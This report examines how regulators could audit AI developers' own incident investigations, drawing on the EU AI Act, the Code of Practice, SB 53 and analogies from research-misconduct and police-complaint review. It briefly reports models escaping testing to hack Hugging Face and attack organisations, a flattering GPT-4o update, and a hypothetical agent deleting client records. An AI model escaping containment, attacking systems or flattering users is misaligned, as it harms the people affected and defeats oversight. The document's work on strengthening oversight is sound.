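# Regulatory process audits of AI developers' own incident investigations

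## What it means to audit an investigation rather than an incident

In a regulatory process audit of an incident investigation, a regulator checks how a company looked into something that went wrong with its own product. The regulator compares the inquiry with the rules set for it and says where it met them and where it fell short, but does not decide what caused the incident. The subject became pressing for artificial intelligence in the summer of 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

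An outside reviewer of such an account starts at a disadvantage. The developer holds the logs, employs the people who understand the system, and has a stake in the findings. It can face fines and lawsuits if the investigation finds that its own staff ignored a warning, but it loses little if the finding is that a customer misused the product. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that developers have complete documentation of their systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that they may not use the best available methods for tracing causes.

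The regulator has few people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts the staff of the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, at 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The regulator may not even know what there is to review. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Self-interest is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a candid developer can still be wrong.

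By December the Commission had replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing them. A regulator in that position has to decide what kind of question to ask about documents that the company under review supplied.

### Three kinds of review

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a furniture retailer a customer-service agent, a program that uses a language model to act on a company's systems as well as to answer questions. The agent receives an instruction to merge duplicate accounts and deletes 4,000 client records. The developer investigates for three weeks and concludes that the retailer had given the agent wider database permissions than the manual recommends.

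In a process audit, the regulator would ask whether the developer investigated properly. Did the investigators save the agent's logs before the system overwrote them? Did they speak to the engineer who had opened a ticket about unwanted deletions a month earlier? Does the cited transcript contain the instruction that the report describes? The regulator can answer these questions without forming a view on the permissions.

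In a merits review, the regulator would make its own judgment about what happened and why, and decide whether the developer's answer is right. It might read the same evidence and conclude that the permissions mattered less than the model's interpretation of "merge" as keeping one account and deleting the rest.

An independent investigation examines the incident itself. A body that the developer does not control decides what to look at and collects its own evidence from both the retailer and the developer, treating the developer's report as one piece of evidence among several. It may also rerun the agent on a copy of the database.

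A process auditor can, without contradiction, fault an inquiry that reached the correct answer. The retailer may really have set the permissions too wide, but the developer may have reached that conclusion by reading only the logs that supported it. A careful team can also follow every rule and still settle on the wrong cause.

A process audit, unlike a merits review, needs a standard that existed beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. Without such a standard, an auditor who objects that the investigators skipped an interview is only saying how they would have run the investigation themselves.

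European law already separates reading a company's papers from examining its model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can send a request for information (RFI), a formal demand for documents or answers. The AI Office sent its first on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each RFI must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the possible fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, according to its *Article 92* page. Escalation after an incident follows the same order, with the regulator moving from a process audit to a merits review or an independent investigation. The parallel is loose, because an Article 92 evaluation concerns a model's compliance and risks and may reveal little about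 what happened on one night in March.

### What the auditor sees

A process audit works from operational records and the investigators' own documents, without model internals. Operational records are the traces that the system and the people around it leave while it runs, such as logs, transcripts, alerts, tickets and messages. Model internals are a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour), its activations (the values the network computes as it handles a particular input), its training code and its training data.

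Transcripts are operational records. They show what went into the system and what came out, and the retailer in the example may hold copies of its own. Written reasoning, the text that many models produce on the way to an answer, also belongs with the operational records, though it looks more like a view of the model's insides. The system writes it while running, and anyone can read it in a log without touching the weights. Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence the same way. Their "activity logs" include prompts, reasoning traces, actions and timestamps, while access to the model falls under a separate heading. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's output. Classing it as internals might therefore give it an authority it lacks. If the agent wrote "these accounts are duplicates, safe to remove", the auditor knows that the model produced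 that sentence before the deletion, but does not yet know why the deletion happened.

The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took three from software testing and added "outside-the-box". With black-box access, an auditor can give the system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and deployed the system, its documentation, and the findings of internal tests.

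An audit of an investigation needs only the documentary part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, a category that also includes source code and training data. Their comparison of audit techniques shows that other levels of access cannot replace the documents. An auditor with full white-box access and nothing else can attack the model in many ways but cannot evaluate the developer's methods, because the model's weights contain no record of a meeting or of a decision to close an inquiry early.

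Documents alone don't give an auditor direct evidence about the AI system. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) goes further, arguing that any AI audit needs at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. By that standard, a process audit based only on documents would hardly count as an AI audit.

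The objection holds only for claims about the model. If the developer's report states that the agent never deletes records when the permissions are correct, no paperwork can confirm it, but an afternoon of queries might refute it. Queries run in June, however, show only how the agent behaves then, possibly after a repair. They cannot show whether anyone investigating the incident read the logs from March.

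### Why a regulator might choose a process audit

Cost is the most obvious reason to audit an investigation rather than the incident itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box evaluations of models. They estimate, roughly by their own account, that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for its auditing. An audit of an investigation closely resembles a governance audit, which examines how a company manages quality and risk. Governance audits are already familiar in other industries, and Stein and colleagues think that private auditors under public oversight may do them more efficiently. The study compares who does the auditing but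 doesn't measure how well it works.

Trade secrets are another reason to begin with the documents. A leak of weights could deprive a developer of its main asset and give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it, and a process audit leaves the weights where they are. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the Commission's procedural rules lists source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things a decision demanding access may cover. Casper and colleagues argue that secure rooms on the developer's premises, restricted remote access and confidentiality terms can reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable with existing practices, so secrecy is a poor reason never to go beyond the documents. The documents also carry some risk, since transcripts can hold users' private information.

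Regulators are also more likely to have the expertise to audit an investigation than to explain the incident themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. A regulator that knew less about the training would struggle to find a better explanation. But inspectors in many fields already have the skills to check which explanations a company tested before it published one, and what it did with the results.

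The last reason is that a process audit leaves the developer responsible for the explanation. If a regulator announces the cause, the developer can fix that one thing and stop investigating, and if the regulator was wrong, it shares the blame for the next incident. Casper and colleagues make a related point about documentation duties, which place more responsibility on developers to set out their methods and can deter them from taking risks.

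The main worry is that a tidy file can hide a poor inquiry. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, for whom an audit is "an active process of making things auditable". A company that expects an audit will learn to run inquiries that pass one. In the furniture case, the file could contain signed interview notes, punctual reports and a complete set of forms. But its scope statement (the document that fixes the dates, systems and questions an investigation covers) could limit the inquiry to one retailer and one night. Nobody would then have looked for deletions at other customers, and an auditor who only ticked off the forms would find nothing missing.

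*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Process audits are one way to do this, provided auditors can examine the records behind the declarations. In the near term, those records may be sparse rather than polished, since Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

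### The stages of an investigation

No common standard sets out how an AI developer must run an investigation from start to finish. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that existing frameworks disagree on monitoring and reporting, and that companies have no standard way to sort incidents by severity. They discuss detection, triage, the preservation of context, reporting and causal analysis. The sequence below includes these steps and others that incident teams ordinarily add.

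1. Detection. Someone or something notices a problem. Automated monitors miss a good deal: Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. In the furniture case, a clerk who cannot find a customer's order may be the first to know.

2. Triage. Staff separate real incidents from false alarms and assign a severity, which usually decides how much effort follows. A low grade at this point can end an inquiry before it begins.

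3. Containment. The team stops the harm, for example by suspending the agent or withdrawing its access to the database. Haste can destroy evidence here, since a restart may wipe the state the agent was in.

4. Preservation. Investigators secure the technical context (logs, permissions, the exact version of the model) and the organisational context, such as who approved what. They may have little time. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days.

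5. Scoping. The company writes the scope statement and names the investigators. From here on, everything they produce or rely on, drafts and interview notes included, makes up the investigation file.

6. Reconstruction. The investigators build a timeline from the records and from interviews, and note where it has gaps.

7. Causal analysis. They ask why the events happened. A root cause analysis is a structured attempt to get beyond the immediate trigger to the underlying reasons. Ezell and colleagues sort candidate causes into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors, by which they mean visible failures in how the agent handled information, with no claim that it thinks as people do.

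8. Reporting. The company tells its management, the regulator and sometimes the public. Reports to a regulator often start well before the analysis is over. The Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks at the outset for a likely cause and leaves the definitive one to the final report, so a developer may be on record with a theory while its investigators are still testing it.

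9. Corrective action. The company changes the system, its procedures or both, and checks that the change works. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic reach this far: according to Uuk, they cover how the two companies altered their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents.

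## The published rules an AI developer's investigation can be checked against

An auditor can fault a developer's inquiry only by pointing to a rule that the developer broke, and most of the law on AI incidents is about reporting them to the authorities. A duty to report sets a deadline, a recipient and a list of contents, so most disputes about it can be settled by checking dates, whereas a duty to investigate concerns the quality of the work that follows. Suppose the developer in the furniture case had written to a regulator on the second day and then done nothing except reread its own manual. It would have met its duty to report, and most of the laws below would not have penalized it for the poor investigation.

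### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes both duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the high-risk category includes uses in recruitment, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone died and two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

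Under the sixth paragraph, a provider that has reported an incident must "without delay, perform the necessary investigations", including a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The paragraph sets no method, minimum evidence or deadline for finishing the investigation. Its timing is also odd, because the duty begins "following the reporting" of the incident, yet a provider can hardly establish a causal link without having already done some investigating. Read literally, the duty doesn't cover those first days, when logs expire and engineers restart machines.

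The rule on altering the system is the most precise part. It requires the provider to notify the authority but not to get permission, so an auditor can compare when the provider changed the system with when it wrote to the authority. Read literally, the rule covers only changes made as part of an investigation. It would not cover an engineer who rolls back the software to stop the harm, even if the rollback destroys the evidence.

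The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would close most of that gap. It treats any change that could harm the authorities' assessment as an alteration that the provider must notify. Authorities are to consider whether the change touched components involved in the incident (through a software update or new configuration, for instance), made data unavailable, or made the sequence of events harder to reconstruct. Examples include overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and editing log files. An auditor could use that list almost unchanged.

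The guidance is not final, however, so an auditor who uses its list of alterations is relying on a proposal. Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance. According to its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers developments up to late July 2026, still listed the final version as unpublished.

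Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed many of the high-risk rules. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. By the Future of Privacy Forum's dates, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An authority that invoked Article 73(6) today would have to explain how a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

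Article 73 would probably still not cover the furniture retailer's agent in 2028, because answering customers and merging their accounts is not an obvious high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 75* page includes a paragraph, added by the Omnibus, under which a developer that builds a high-risk system on its own model will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The developer will still have the same duty to investigate.

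### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The companies in the news in 2026 mainly make general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate clause. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must keep track of, document and report to the AI Office, without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The clause doesn't expressly require providers to investigate. Documenting an incident arguably requires some investigation, but an auditor couldn't infer from that how thorough the investigation had to be.

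The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the missing detail. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. Their reports must give the dates, the harm and those affected, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done or plans to do. They must also include a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. Signatories must add patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect with the incident, such as near misses. If they lack any of this information, they must record that.

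This is the closest thing to a published standard for an AI developer's investigation. Its last requirement is especially useful because an auditor can look for gaps that the company should have disclosed in its report but didn't. The root cause analysis covers the model's prompts, outputs and safeguards, but not why a manager closed a ticket or who approved the permissions. In the furniture case, the engineer's ticket about unwanted deletions could be included only as a near miss, and only if the company chose to connect it to the incident.

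The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Because the developer has a large say in when an incident counts as resolved, it can influence when the final report is due.

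Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined when the Code appeared. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, so a departure from it is evidence of a breach but not automatically a breach. The Code also gives signatories some discretion, since they report to the best of their knowledge and in as much detail as the incident's severity warrants, and they make the first judgment on severity. The Commission added a reporting template for these models in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

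### American laws and the White House accord

The incident provisions of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly require notification. A developer of frontier models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, but the developer does not have to look for a cause. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. An intrusion that injures nobody would generally have to qualify under a narrower category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and so raise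 the risk of catastrophe.

The statute does not expressly allow the Office of Emergency Services to demand the records behind a report or ask further questions. The Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and can use its general subpoena powers under California law. The Attorney General could obtain the investigation file this way, but only when investigating a suspected breach.

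SB 53 sets one indirect standard. Large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If a developer promised in its framework to use investigators from outside the affected team, an auditor could check whether it had done so. An auditor would have little to check if the framework made few commitments.

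New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess developers and publish annual reports. The reporting clause covers only the notice, so the company decides how to investigate. Whether the new office will ask to see investigation files probably depends on how broadly it uses its power to assess developers.

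The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Breaking one may embarrass a company, but the Accord alone gives no authority the legal power to demand records. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The commitments Reuters described did not include rules for investigating incidents, though the minimum standards could.

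### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model provider to supply the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lawyers may answer on a client's behalf, but the client stays fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Providers that ignore a request or answer it falsely can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. The Commission can also ask follow-up questions, since nothing limits it to one request.

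A developer might still object to handing over interview notes and drafts. The Commission's power extends only to what is necessary for assessing compliance with the Act, and Article 55 contains no explicit duty to investigate well, so the company could argue that its notes are irrelevant. The Commission could fairly reply that it can't tell whether a report contained the relevant information without seeing the material the investigators had. No court has ruled on the question.

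The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 without waiting for inadequate answers from the provider if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Before asking for access to the model, the European Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. This dialogue may be more useful for a process audit than access to the model.

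The Omnibus added stronger powers in a new Article 75a, but they apply to AI systems, not to models as such. They cover products built on a model by its developer or another company in the same group, as well as AI in very large online platforms. For these systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and order a company to retain data and documents. The power to order retention matters a great deal where a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days.

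The powers therefore don't match the standards well. The Code gives the fullest account of what an investigation should cover, but it applies to models, where the AI Office is mainly limited to written questions and evaluations. Inspections and retention orders are available for products, but the explicit duty to investigate product incidents has little practical effect before December 2027.

### The requests of 2026

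The AI Office sent at least some of its first requests before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. One set of requests concerned training data and copyright, and the other concerned safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the safety requests covered protection against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems, the access that outside evaluators get, what the company does with their recommendations, and monitoring after release. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the Commission did not name the recipients.

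By then OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the European Commission on the summer's incidents, and had done so before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials said the Commission would decide later whether to follow up more formally. The scientific panel held a special meeting about losses of control on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Days later, Henna Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests for information at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

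The press then disagreed about what to call this. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, used the same word, relying on that report, and Punto Informatico announced that an investigation had begun. In December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. Calling the requests an investigation has some basis in the Act, since a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024) lists requests for documents among the ways the AI Office can investigate possible infringements. But no formal proceedings had opened, so "request for information" is the safer term.

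The date of the questions about the incidents is also uncertain. In Dublin, Virkkunen described requests "addressing issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which closely matches the August safety requests. ECO reported that she told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's sources said the AI Office approached the companies in October. There may have been two rounds of questions, or the October announcement may have referred partly to the earlier letters.

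In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's sources add that it wanted more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. None of the reported questions were about how the companies had run their inquiries, and none were requests for an investigation file. The Commission was still finding out what had happened, which is a sensible place for a regulator to begin, but the answers will give it the developers' conclusions without the means to check how they reached them.

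### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents occurred, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point, as a recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) explains. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents.

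The Commission takes a wider view. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This position is appealing because a law on dangerous models that did not cover an escape would be strange, but the wording of the Act counts against it. The definition depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where its effects are felt. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which fits an accidental escape badly.

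A narrower argument looks stronger. The same recital says the obligations apply once the provider puts the model on the market after its research. If a company later sells the model that escaped, the AI Office can ask whether its risk assessment took the escape into account, without claiming authority over the test itself. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much would depend on which model did what, and on whether that model or a closely related one was already on sale at the time.

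If the exclusion holds, the developer of an unreleased model may have no duty under the Act to report or investigate an escape. The Code would then matter more, because its signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. An auditor could hold them to that commitment, though it is voluntary. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's interpretation to lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

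### Which rules an auditor can test

The table below sorts the rules by what an auditor could establish from records alone. "Partly" means that an auditor could tell from the records whether the company took the required step, but not whether it did enough. The last five rows list subjects that the AI Act, the Code and SB 53 leave to the developer, unless the developer has made its own commitments on them.

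| Source | Rule or subject | What the auditor would compare | Testable from records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 73(6) | Inform authorities before altering the system | Change logs against the time of the notice | Yes, though the meaning of "altering" rests on draft guidance |
| AI Act, Art. 73(2)–(4) | Report within 15, 10 or 2 days | First alert or ticket against the date of the report | Yes, apart from disputes over when the company became "aware" |
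| AI Act, Art. 73(6) | Investigate "without delay" | Date of the report against the first investigative step | Partly: no fixed limit |
| AI Act, Art. 73(6) | Carry out a risk assessment and corrective action | Dated documents and later changes to the system | Partly |
| AI Act, Art. 73(6) | Perform the "necessary investigations" | Nothing definite | No: too vague |
| AI Act, Art. 55(1)(c) | Document and report "relevant information" | Internal incident records against the report | Partly: "relevant" is open |
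| Code of Practice | Describe the chain of events, inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | The report against transcripts, logs and alerts | Yes for accuracy, no for depth |
| Code of Practice | Record missing information | Gaps in the logs against gaps that the report admits | Yes |
| Code of Practice | Update every four weeks; final report 60 days after resolution | Dates of successive reports | Yes, but the developer has a large say in the date of resolution |
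| Code of Practice | Keep documentation for five years | The company's archive | Yes |
| SB 53 | Report within 15 days | Date of discovery against the date of the report | Yes |
| SB 53 | Follow the company's own published framework | The framework against the investigation file | Depends on how specific the framework is |
| RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | Date of the company's determination against the date of the report | Yes, from January 2027 |
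| No rule | Who sets the scope, and who may narrow it | | No criterion |
| No rule | Whether investigators are independent of the team under review | | No criterion |
| No rule | Whom the investigators must interview | | No criterion |
| No rule | What happens to drafts and rejected explanations | | No criterion |
| No rule | When the company may close the inquiry | | No criterion |

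## How regulators in other fields review investigations they did not run

Regulators in other fields have written rules on most of the subjects that AI law leaves to the developer, such as who may investigate, whom they must interview and when they may stop. They have also had to decide how far a reviewer may go when the investigators followed every rule but their conclusion still looks doubtful. Their answers build on an older practice in administrative law, in which a reviewer examines how an official reached a decision but leaves the decision to the official.

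### Reviewing a decision without remaking it

When someone challenges a council or a minister by judicial review in England, the judge looks at how the official reached the decision, including whether the law gave the official that power and whether the official heard the people affected and considered what mattered. If the official failed on any of these points, the court usually quashes the decision and sends it back, and the official may lawfully reach the same decision again. Judges look at the decision itself mainly when it is so unreasonable that no sensible authority could have made it, a test named after the 1947 Wednesbury case.

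American courts work in a similar way but read more of the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about a federal rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court held that a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. It also held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, and a judge has to read the evidence to apply that test. Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with new ones in court. An auditor could similarly give little weight to a developer's reasons if they first appear after the regulator's letter arrives.

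Ombudsmen, who handle complaints about public bodies, have more freedom to collect evidence and less power to give orders. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, the British ombudsman for central government can demand files and question officials to look for maladministration, a loose term covering delay, bias, neglect and similar failings. The Act bars the ombudsman from questioning the merits of a discretionary decision that officials made without maladministration.

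The practice doesn't fit incident investigations perfectly. Courts defer to officials because a legislature gave those officials the choice, and many public decisions have several acceptable answers. The furniture retailer's records disappeared for particular reasons, and no legislature gave the developer the right to decide what those reasons were. A regulator that leaves the explanation to the developer does so for practical reasons, which justify less deference than a court shows a minister.

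### Checking a firm's own controls

Management-based regulation applies a restraint similar to that of judicial review, but to the way a company runs itself rather than to single decisions. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare it with two more familiar methods, telling a factory which equipment to install and limiting what comes out of its chimney. Under the management-based approach, the government requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep records. Inspectors then check the plan and whether the staff follow it. American meat plants work under rules of this kind. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets controls there and logs the results.

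Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation, which requires firms to make and follow their own plans, suits industries whose firms differ too much for a single technical rule and whose results the government can't easily measure. Both conditions hold for AI developers' investigations, since AI agents fail in many different ways and there is no instrument for measuring the quality of an investigation. California's rule that large developers must follow their own published frameworks is a version of this method. A firm plans carefully when planning serves its own interests, but otherwise it may write a plan mainly to satisfy the inspector. Inspectors therefore need to know enough about the business to tell the difference.

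### University misconduct inquiries

When someone accuses a scientist of fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising research that the US Public Health Service funds, the scientist's university investigates. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, then reviews the university's investigation. The regulation governing both, 42 CFR Part 93, dates from 2005. ORI (2024) revised it in light of experience with the old version, public concern about research integrity and universities' questions about the procedure.

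eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, contains the current test. ORI must determine whether the university acted in a timely and fair manner, in accordance with the regulation, and with "sufficient thoroughness, objectivity, and competence to support the conclusions". The last four words matter most, because they tie the amount of work to the claim that rests on it. A university might need a few days to establish that one image in one paper is a copy of another. It would need far longer to show that a scientist's entire output is sound. The reviewer therefore has to read the conclusion before judging whether the inquiry was thorough.

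eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions* sets duties for the university on most of the subjects where an auditor of an AI developer has no criterion. Investigators must have no unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest with the accused, the complainant or the witnesses. They must interview the accused scientist, the complainant and anyone else available whom they can reasonably identify as having relevant information. They must record and transcribe each interview, number the exhibits and let the interviewee correct the transcript. Where possible, the university must secure and inventory the evidence before or when it tells the accused about the allegation.

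Other duties limit how narrowly the university can define its inquiry and how early it can stop. Investigators must pursue every significant lead, including signs of further misconduct. They have 180 days to finish and need ORI's agreement to take longer. If a scientist confesses and the university wants to close the case, it must tell ORI in advance and explain how it established that the confession covered all the misconduct. A university that decides at the outset not to look into an allegation must keep enough documentation for ORI to review that decision later. The equivalent at an AI company would be a record of why someone closed an incident report without investigating it.

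ORI receives the university's report, an inventory of the evidence, the interview transcripts, any forensic analyses and the accused scientist's comments on the draft. The inventory can leave out records that the university secured but did not consider or rely on, so evidence that a selective investigator ignored may be missing from it. However, the university must keep all the secured evidence for seven years, and ORI can demand any of it.

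If the record of a university's investigation is deficient, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) can send it back with instructions. If a university breaks the rules, ORI can reprimand it, order corrective action, place it under special monitoring or have the Department of Health and Human Services take over its misconduct proceedings. After a substantial or repeated failure, ORI can revoke the assurance that a university needs to receive Public Health Service research funds.

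The 2024 revision also clarified the boundary between process and merits. The earlier text, reproduced in FindLaw's *ORI review of research misconduct proceedings*, put the test of thoroughness in the same list as the powers to develop evidence and to decide whether misconduct had occurred. Under the current text, ORI reviews the university's record and procedure and then decides whether to close the case or proceed. If it proceeds, the process audit escalates to a merits review, in which ORI can gather more material, run its own analyses and make its own finding of misconduct.

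Bloomberg Law's *Investigating Allegations of Research Fraud*, a commentary on the earlier version, notes that ORI can ask a university for clarification but cannot cure procedural faults afterward. The university can make up for some faults, such as a missed interview, but not for others, such as an overwritten disk. The commentary also disputes the common belief that a university's findings become final only when ORI approves them. Similarly, a regulator that closes its audit of an AI developer's investigation has not endorsed the developer's account of the cause, though the developer may be tempted to present the closure as an endorsement.

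### Police complaints in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales handle most complaints against themselves. A complainant who is unhappy with the result can ask for a review. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) reviews the more serious cases, and local policing bodies, usually elected commissioners, review the rest.

In a review of a police complaint, the reviewer has to decide whether the outcome was "reasonable and proportionate". The current *Statutory guidance on the police complaints system* (2020), from the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), tells reviewers that a review is more than a quality check and that they should reach their own conclusions. It also tells them to focus more on whether the outcome suits the complaint than on the process behind it, which is almost the reverse of a process audit. Yet the IOPC tells complainants that a review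 is not a re-investigation, and that it will not investigate the original incident.

Reviewers reconcile these instructions by examining the process to judge the outcome. They check whether the force understood the complaint, addressed every allegation, and followed reasonable lines of enquiry. If it dropped a line of enquiry, they look for a sound reason. They also check whether it weighed the evidence fairly and reached findings that follow logically from it. IOPC's *Reviews* (2020), a practical guide, advises reviewers who would have preferred a different outcome to let the existing one stand if it is reasonable and proportionate, and to pass on any comments separately.

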